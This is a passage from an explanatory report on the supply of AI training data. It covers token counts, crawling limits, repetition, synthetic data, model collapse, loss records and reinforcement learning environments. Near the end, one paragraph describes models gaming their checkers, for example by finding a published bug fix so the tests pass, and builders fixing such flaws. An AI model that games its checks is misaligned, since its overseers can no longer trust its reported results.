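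| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 2026 | About 30 trillion, including images |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

The largest of these datasets is about 13% of the estimated stock. If datasets had grown 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Llama 4 Scout was ahead of that trend, but none of the 2026 models listed here comes near 58 trillion. If the developers that publish their figures are typical, the stock will last longer than the 2024 projection implied. They may not be, since the companies with the most computing power often disclose the least. OpenAI and Google gave no dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion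 tokens from estimates of the models' training compute.

The counts are also only roughly comparable, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. According to *Motif 3* (2026), that model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if counted by the methods of several other models. The totals can include repeated and machine-written text, so they don't measure how much distinct human writing a model has seen. Adding them together would count some text more than once, because developers draw on the same sources. About 70% of Motif 3's training text, for example, comes from a collection that Nvidia made public.

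These models train on far more text for their computing than the Chinchilla rule recommends. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses only 49 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek. It trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 for each parameter in use, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinchilla rule would suggest less than 6 trillion tokens for that much computing. If developers kept to DeepSeek's ratio, 300 trillion tokens would run out at about 8×10²⁶ FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the computing it would take under the Chinchilla rule. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hoffmann and colleagues measured their ratio on models that use every parameter for every token. If all 1.6 trillion parameters are counted, DeepSeek's ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla rule.

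Even developers that publish a total for their training data say little about what is in it. DeepSeek's model card refers to public internet information and licensed third-party data. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that DeepSeek's technical report names no specific datasets or licensors. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close any one developer is to using all the good text it can get. There are some hints that good text is becoming scarce. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited, and Moonshot chose a training method meant to learn more from each token.

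### Publishers' restrictions on crawling

Some of the public web is closed to AI developers, or may soon be. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid, or they can forbid crawling in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. It found that within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

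If the same 45% applied to the whole web and every developer complied, the stock would fall from 300 to 165 trillion tokens. The largest run it could support under the Chinchilla rule would fall from 2.7×10²⁸ to about 8×10²⁷ FLOP. At the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues assumed, the text would run out about eight months earlier.

Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume of training text. Individual authors seldom have the means to prove that a developer used their work or to sue over it. Large publishers do, but they can also sell access, and OpenAI had already reached agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. The effect on quality could be greater, because the owners of books and established news outlets are best able to refuse access. Longpre's figures are consistent with this, since the restrictions fell most heavily on the best-maintained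 sites.

### Text outside the public web

People write a great deal that search engines never index. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. They divided each platform's text by its share of web traffic to get a rough total of 760 trillion tokens for closed platforms, which they expected to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

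Private messages may amount to even more. In 2020 Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day. At 4.5 tokens each, that is 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. The true figure is probably higher, because messages in the sample they used averaged 5.7 words, or about seven tokens by their own conversion. For email, they guessed that a tenth of all messages are unique, which would add around 600 trillion tokens a year.

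Adding closed platforms and messages to a high estimate of the indexed web could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens. The extra text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, and developers are unlikely to get most of it. Using private messages would seriously violate privacy and probably bring legal challenges. The text also belongs to competing companies, and much of it is short and repetitive.

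Books matter more for their quality than their volume. Google counted about 130 million distinct titles in 2010. At 100,000 tokens each, they would total 13 trillion tokens, about 4% of the effective stock. Many are under copyright or have never been digitised.

Transcribing video would not add much either. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video. People speak roughly two and a half words a second, so even if somebody talked throughout every video, the transcripts would contain only about 33 trillion tokens.

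The images and video themselves could add far more. Epoch AI counted each image and each second of video as 22 tokens and estimated that together they would add around 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the raw text of the web. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and the number of tokens per image, it put the total supply in 2030 at 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP. The upper end assumes, among other things, that developers repeat the data ten times and that an image is worth 100 tokens of text. There is little evidence on how much training on images and video improves a model's reasoning or writing, so this range is a much weaker basis for a forecast than the estimate for text.

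Companies could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is roughly 90 trillion tokens, less than a third of the effective stock. Kokotajlo and Karnofsky's claim that money can buy the missing data is therefore plausible for small amounts of specialised material, but not for the quantities of ordinary text that pretraining uses.

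## Repeated, rewritten and machine-written text

A developer that has used all the good text it can get can train on the same text again, have a model rewrite it, or have a model write new text. All three cost less than paying people to write, and published experiments show roughly how much each extends the supply.

### Training on the same text again

Most early large language models were trained on each document once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of training for several passes, or epochs, over the same text. They trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters on parts of the C4 web collection and measured each model's loss on unseen text. Two of the largest models were each trained on 178 billion tokens. The model trained on 44 billion distinct tokens, repeated four times, had a loss only 0.5% higher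 than the model trained on text without repeats.

They described the results with this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been as useful as all the passes together. The constant R*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With R* at 15, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, and all the passes together are worth at most 16 times the distinct text.

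The table applies the formula to 100 trillion distinct tokens, roughly the amount of good public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 370 trillion |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,050 trillion |
| 40 | 4,000 trillion | 1,490 trillion |
| No limit | – | 1,600 trillion |

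The usual estimate of the stock, 300 trillion tokens, already includes some repetition, because Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the amount of distinct text by three. Multiplying the 300 trillion by 16 would therefore count repetition twice. Even endless repetition of the distinct text would be equivalent to far fewer tokens than the 5,800 trillion that the Chinchilla rule gives for the short-horizon median in Bio Anchors.

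The formula also overestimates the value of repeated text when the number of passes is large. It assumes that another pass can never make a model worse, but some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 passes got worse partway through. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided this assumption by measuring the value of repetition directly. For each model size, they recorded the loss after one pass over various amounts of fresh text. They could then look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as any run that used repeated text.

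A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one, but value fell quickly in later passes. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The earlier formula gives about 25. Part of the difference may arise because Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which limits memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero. Their models were also small, with at most 361 million parameters in the main experiment.

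If these results hold for large models, five passes over 100 trillion tokens are about as useful as one pass over 300 trillion fresh tokens, and ten passes are about as useful as one over 550 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for a similar gain, of three to five times, so ordinary repetition probably adds little to their estimate.

If a developer enlarges its model but not its text, the best number of passes over that text falls. With a billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong got the lowest loss after about 15 passes for a model of 127 million parameters, but after only about four for one of 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four. Compared with a single pass, twelve passes improved models trained on web text but worsened those trained on code.

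Developers can also repeat only their best material. When half of a model's training tokens came from a subset used twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Using the subset eight times raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.03. The repeats have to be spread out, because training on each portion of text several times in a row raised the loss by as much as 0.46.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that computer code can also partly substitute for prose. Filling half of the training data with Python did not lower a model's average score on 19 language tasks. Doubling a small collection of prose with code and training on the result four times would provide eight times as many useful tokens. This is most helpful for languages with little written text. The largest developers already train on a great deal of code, so they have less to gain.

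### Spending more computing on the same text

These experiments mostly used standard training methods, developed when text was plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) asked how a developer should train a model if text were fixed and compute unlimited. With standard training on 200 million tokens of web text, models soon began to memorise the text, and adding parameters or passes then made them worse. With weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual, performance kept improving as models grew.

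Kim and colleagues improved the results further with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Each model learns somewhat different things from the same text, so averaging cancels some of their errors. Extrapolating to unlimited computing, they estimated that the combined method could match their baseline with about a fifth of the text. The baseline already used repeated passes over the text, so this gain is in addition to the one from ordinary repetition. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computing, but they trained a single model an eighth of its size to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit.

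Diffusion language models use repeated text differently. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a document trains it on the same predictions. A diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and each pass hides different ones. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found that repeated text remained almost as useful to such models as fresh text for up to about 100 passes, and estimated R* at around 500. When fresh text is plentiful, though, diffusion models need much more computing than ordinary ones to reach the same loss.

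Both results come from datasets about a million times smaller than the web, and nobody has published a similar test at the largest scale. The methods also use up computing, which Bio Anchors treats as the scarce resource. At the growth in computing Cotra assumed, if a developer needs ten times as many FLOP to make up for missing text, the shortage delays the predicted progress by two or three years but doesn't stop it.

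Better selection of text has helped more than either method so far. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public training methods and datasets of 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and the newer methods by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warned that large models may gain less from careful selection, since they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which then has to be repeated more often.

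### Rewriting web pages and generating textbooks

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model of 7 billion parameters rewrite web pages in particular styles, such as encyclopaedia entries or questions and answers. They gave it passages of at most about 300 tokens, because it tended to leave things out of longer ones. They then mixed the new versions with the original pages in equal amounts. Small models trained on the mixture learned about three times as fast as models trained on the original pages alone. The originals were still useful because they contain the misspellings and odd formatting that a model will encounter in practice.

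Generating textbook-style material takes more planning, because a model given the same request many times produces similar text each time. Developers start with a long list of topics or short extracts from real documents. They combine each one with an intended reader and a format, such as a lesson for schoolchildren or a set of university exercises, and then filter out duplicates and poor answers. Microsoft popularised this approach with its small Phi models. About 40% of the training mixture for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in 2024, was synthetic, and another 15% was rewritten web pages. Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4, which had generated much of its training material, on difficult science and mathematics questions. However, Microsoft found that models trained only on synthetic text were weak on factual knowledge.

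The most systematic comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025), based on more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages. With a large training budget, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Textbook-style material alone did worse than web text in many subjects, especially with small budgets. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Using a writer model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably improve the training data.

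DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation, reported similar gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Models trained up to 7.7 times faster on its rewritten text than on ordinary web data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of the company's mixture also beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of Cosmopedia, an open collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. How developers produce synthetic text therefore seems to matter at least as much as how much they use.

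Rewritten text can speed up training without increasing the supply of text by the same amount. A small model may learn faster from rewritten pages because they are clearer, or because the model that rewrote them added things it had learned from its own much larger training set. Neither effect would necessarily help a developer whose best model has already learned from nearly all the available text. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a training set in this way, but they expected progress in pretraining to stall if it cannot.

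*Kimi K2* reports an experiment that comes closer to answering this. Moonshot trained an early version of the model on the same source text in three different ways, then tested the model's factual knowledge with short questions. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8%, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. Most of the improvement over plain repetition therefore came from the first rewritten version. For the final model, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice.

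Rewriting a text can make its facts easier to learn, but it can't add an observation that neither the text nor the model rewriting it contains. To produce new knowledge, a model needs an outside check on what it writes, such as a program that runs its code or verifies its proof. Developers obtain a lot of this checked data by scoring a model's attempts at tasks.

### Model collapse

Some researchers feared that training on synthetic text would make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost the rare parts of the original data, and after enough rounds their output became repetitive and little like that data. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse.

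The main cause is sampling. Suppose that one in a thousand human texts mentions an obscure fact, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A second model trained only on those texts then cannot learn it, and neither can its successors. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A fact found in half of the texts would hardly be affected. Real models also introduce errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and training does not find the best possible parameters.

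In this example every model learns only from its predecessor's output, which is not how developers normally work. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human data and added each new round of synthetic data to it. Under that approach, at least one text mentioning the obscure fact in the example would always remain. They proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows without limit if each round replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.6 times the error from human data alone if the data accumulate. Their experiments with small language models followed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much milder.

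Even with accumulation, adding synthetic text leaves less room for human text if the training budget is fixed. Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, trained each new model on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data and found a slow decline instead of a collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical case in which even 1% synthetic data stops larger training sets from improving a model. This result holds only if the synthetic data differ systematically from the real data and the developer treats the two alike. Developers usually filter synthetic text and choose the proportions by experiment.

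Kang and colleagues looked for signs of collapse after a single round of generation. They found none with rewritten web pages at the scales they tested, but mixtures containing textbook-style material showed some of the predicted patterns. Collapse is a reason to keep human text and limit the share of purely generated text, but it is weak evidence that synthetic data cannot help at all. Developers will also still have the human-written web pages they have already archived.

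### What the loss records of 2026 show

If text had already become a serious limit, the largest developers' base models (models that have only been pretrained) should have stopped getting much better at predicting text. Outsiders had little way to check this until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on text prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure of prediction to compare models and agree on safety standards.

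The record gives each model's log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss in the Chinchilla formula. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training.

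METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and where Bio Anchors' author now works, analysed the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found a sharp break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gives to the correct next token therefore went from growing roughly 2% a year to growing 17%.

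The improvement since GPT-5.2 shows that whatever had held pretraining back was not a fixed limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone who had seen only those figures could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was running out of useful text.

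In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. If so, the slow years are weak evidence about the supply of text. The recent pace is also partly catch-up, so extending the steeper line far into the future would be a mistake.

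There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between them. That change came well before the 2026 break, so it is unlikely to explain it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small. Mowshowitz thought an artefact unlikely. Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also shows loss falling over time. (This is Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

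Testing on code is a bigger problem for anyone studying the supply of text, because loss on code could keep falling after improvement on ordinary prose had slowed. A developer can improve a model's predictions of code by putting more code in the training mixture, which Raschka mentions as a likely source of gains. Models can also write large amounts of new code, and a computer can run it to check that it works.

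The curve also doesn't show how OpenAI achieved the improvement. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate larger runs from better methods. To judge the supply of text, one would also need to know how many distinct tokens each model was trained on, how often they were repeated, and how many were machine-written. In their main projection, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock in about 2028, so rapid improvement in 2026 is compatible with their estimate. The improvement does count against the stronger view that a lack of text had already ended progress in pretraining.

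Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, at a fixed pretraining loss, the scores of reasoning models that anyone can download rose about half as fast on a similar index as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

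Ivanov was unsure whether the result would carry over to the leading closed models, or to a world in which pretraining had really stopped improving. If it did, a complete halt in pretraining would slow progress by about half, at least while developers could keep finding tasks to train their models on.

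## Reinforcement learning as a source of training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. A developer needs tasks and a way to score the attempts, but much less human-written text than pretraining requires. Since 2024, the leading developers have relied heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers and writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

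### How training on checkable tasks works

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a collection of tasks, each with a prompt and a checker. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind of checker, which scores an attempt 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each task several times, often 16 or 64, and writes out its reasoning each time. The developer compares each attempt's score with the average for that task, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

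If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. GRPO, a widely used method, divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives each success a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

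Developers also keep successful attempts and use them as ordinary training text. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, and heard that this is practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable checker is hard to build. A single good attempt is enough to train on, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores.

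A model trained by reinforcement learning can write much more text than its training problems contain. In a small experiment, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a model of 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the model made about 1.6 million attempts, or 34 per problem. Each attempt could be up to 16,384 tokens long. If every attempt had reached that limit, the model would have written 27 billion tokens, while the problems would total about 5 million tokens at 100 tokens each.

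### Feedback per token

The disadvantage of reinforcement learning is that the model learns little from each token it writes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compared it with pretraining by estimating the feedback from each in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord put the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of training. In reinforcement learning, an attempt graded only as a success or failure provides at most one bit, however long it is.

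| Training | Bits per token | Tokens needed for a million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, after the early stages | 3 | 330,000 |
| Scored attempt of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 10 billion |
| Scored attempt of 1 million tokens | 0.000001 | 1 trillion |

Ord thought 10,000 tokens was a reasonable length for an attempt by the first reasoning models, and a million for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. A million-token attempt provides about 3 million times less information per token than pretraining. This assumes that each attempt provides one bit, the highest possible average, which requires the model to succeed half the time. If it succeeds in only 2% of attempts, the average is 0.14 bits.

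These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they count all information equally. The exact wording of a forum comment is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Developers can also give partial credit, and Forethought suggests that scoring each intermediate step could greatly increase the feedback from every task, though this would be a one-time gain. The comparison is therefore better for explaining why reinforcement learning uses so much computing than for predicting how much a model will gain from it.

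### How performance grows with computing

OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was the first widely known model to gain strong reasoning skills through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek followed in 2025 with R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

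OpenAI published charts of how its models improved during training, but removed the numbers from the compute axis. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) works out the scale from the spacing. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. A later chart showed scores rising from 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold, with o3 accounting for the last tenfold increase.

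Such increases at first added little to the total computing used for training, because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025, and Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra computing were nearly over. Epoch AI had similarly expected reinforcement learning to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year and then grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

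Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but is cautious about his estimate of the returns, which depends on a few points from unlabelled charts. Developers have also probably found more efficient methods and better tasks since o3. Low feedback per token doesn't by itself explain slow improvement. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing as pretraining for the same gain, its gains would start later but be just as large for each tenfold increase in computing. Models kept improving quickly in 2026, but pretraining improved too, so it is hard to tell from the finished models whether Ord was right.

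Khatri and colleagues offer better evidence, because they ran the experiments themselves and report the computing they used. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model of 8 billion parameters solving mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. This formula described the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of computing, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the rate rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%.

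Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Many popular adjustments to the method made training faster without raising the ceiling much, but calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, so a developer whose run is close to its ceiling has to change the model or the tasks, or improve the method.

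The forecasts are less reliable for subjects outside the training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Mathematics scores stayed close to the predictions, but coding and planning scores were much more erratic. The model trained only on mathematics kept gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of compute, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

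### Whether training adds new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, pretraining data still limits what the model can do. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

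A base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in an easier test. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 questions it answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They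 concluded that current training brought out reasoning the base model already had, and that training on a stronger model's answers could add new reasoning. They left open whether longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction would do more.

Others have since reported that reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found such an increase after prolonged training, and Wen and colleagues, who found that the comparison with the base model can change when graders check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

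Cheng and colleagues found both results in their own experiments. Their mathematics-trained model usually solved fewer mathematics problems than its base model when each had 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, success rose after training from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions from each model to each question. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with the base model's 3.24, although 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. The 12.7% figure is weak evidence of new strategies, because a base model that uses a strategy 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not using it in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues proved that shifting a model's preferences among strategies it already has can produce both the gains and the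 losses.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one matters less for long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 necessary steps right half the time will finish about one task in a million. If training raises its reliability to 95% a step, it will finish 36% of tasks. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete many software tasks that earlier models could not, however much computing they used when run.

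### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A computer can confirm that every step of a Lean proof follows from the ones before, even when no person has solved the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an internal system's proof that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the system's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

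OpenAI released 706 further results in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Lean version is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann, by the end of the year.

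Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long searches by the finished models all contributed to such results, and people contributed to some of them. The results therefore don't settle whether reinforcement learning alone creates new abilities. They do show that AI can go well beyond existing human work in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Each verified proof also gives developers new, high-quality text to train on, without their having to find a person who could have written it.

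Even here, the checker tests only part of what people want from a proof. Lean can verify this proof of the Riemann hypothesis but can't measure how much it helps anyone understand primes. Mathematicians also hoped that a proof would contain ideas useful in other areas, and they will have to study this one to find out whether it does.

### Environments, checkers and expert time

Outside mathematics, developers have to build much of what they train models on. An environment might be code with a bug to fix, or a working copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to make a table. According to the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies now sell environments. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks mostly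 cost $200 to $2,000, and an exclusive contract costs four or five times as much as a shared one.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that developers should be willing to pay a few thousand dollars for a good task. They expected a model's attempt at a task to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of Grok 4, each attempt would cost $7.50, and a training run with 64 attempts at the task would cost $480. Using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400, most of which would be wasted if the task were badly made. All three work at Mechanize, which sells training environments. The true cost is also probably lower, because the public price of a model includes the developer's profit. But the argument is sound as long as the compute costs more than writing the task.

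The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the hardest part was producing more tasks without letting the quality fall. Experts are fairly easy to find, but somebody has to manage them, check their work and make sure they are not having a language model do it. Money does not seem to be the main limit. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion.

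Buyers worry most about models that game the score. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the published solution, or find it in a later version of the same code. The checker checks only whether the tests pass, so training makes the model more likely to cheat next time. Builders therefore have to let a model try to cheat each checker, fix any flaw it finds, and repeat this many times. Some requirements are also hard to check. For example, several programs may pass the same tests, although an experienced engineer would see that one will be much easier to maintain.

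Tasks also have to be at the right level of difficulty. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 attempts will succeed and provide something to learn from. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Buyers often ask for a success rate of at least 2% or 3% and may drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, more tasks become too easy, so developers must keep making harder ones.

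Generating tasks by computer would increase the supply. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that this is necessary because the usual collections contain at most a few hundred hand-written tasks, and training needs far more. Erdil and colleagues instead expected developers to move towards fewer tasks, built by hand by full-time experts, because generated tasks tend to be alike and give weaker feedback. Both could be right for different subjects, since a program can generate endless arithmetic or logic puzzles but is less likely to generate a realistic simulation of an accounting department.

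Demand for expert time has created a large business. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. By mid-2026, Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, had revenue of roughly $2 billion a year. Forethought warns that figures like this overstate the work that goes into the leading models, because they include the sellers' margins, ordinary piecework and sales to other customers.

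### Data better than the best human work

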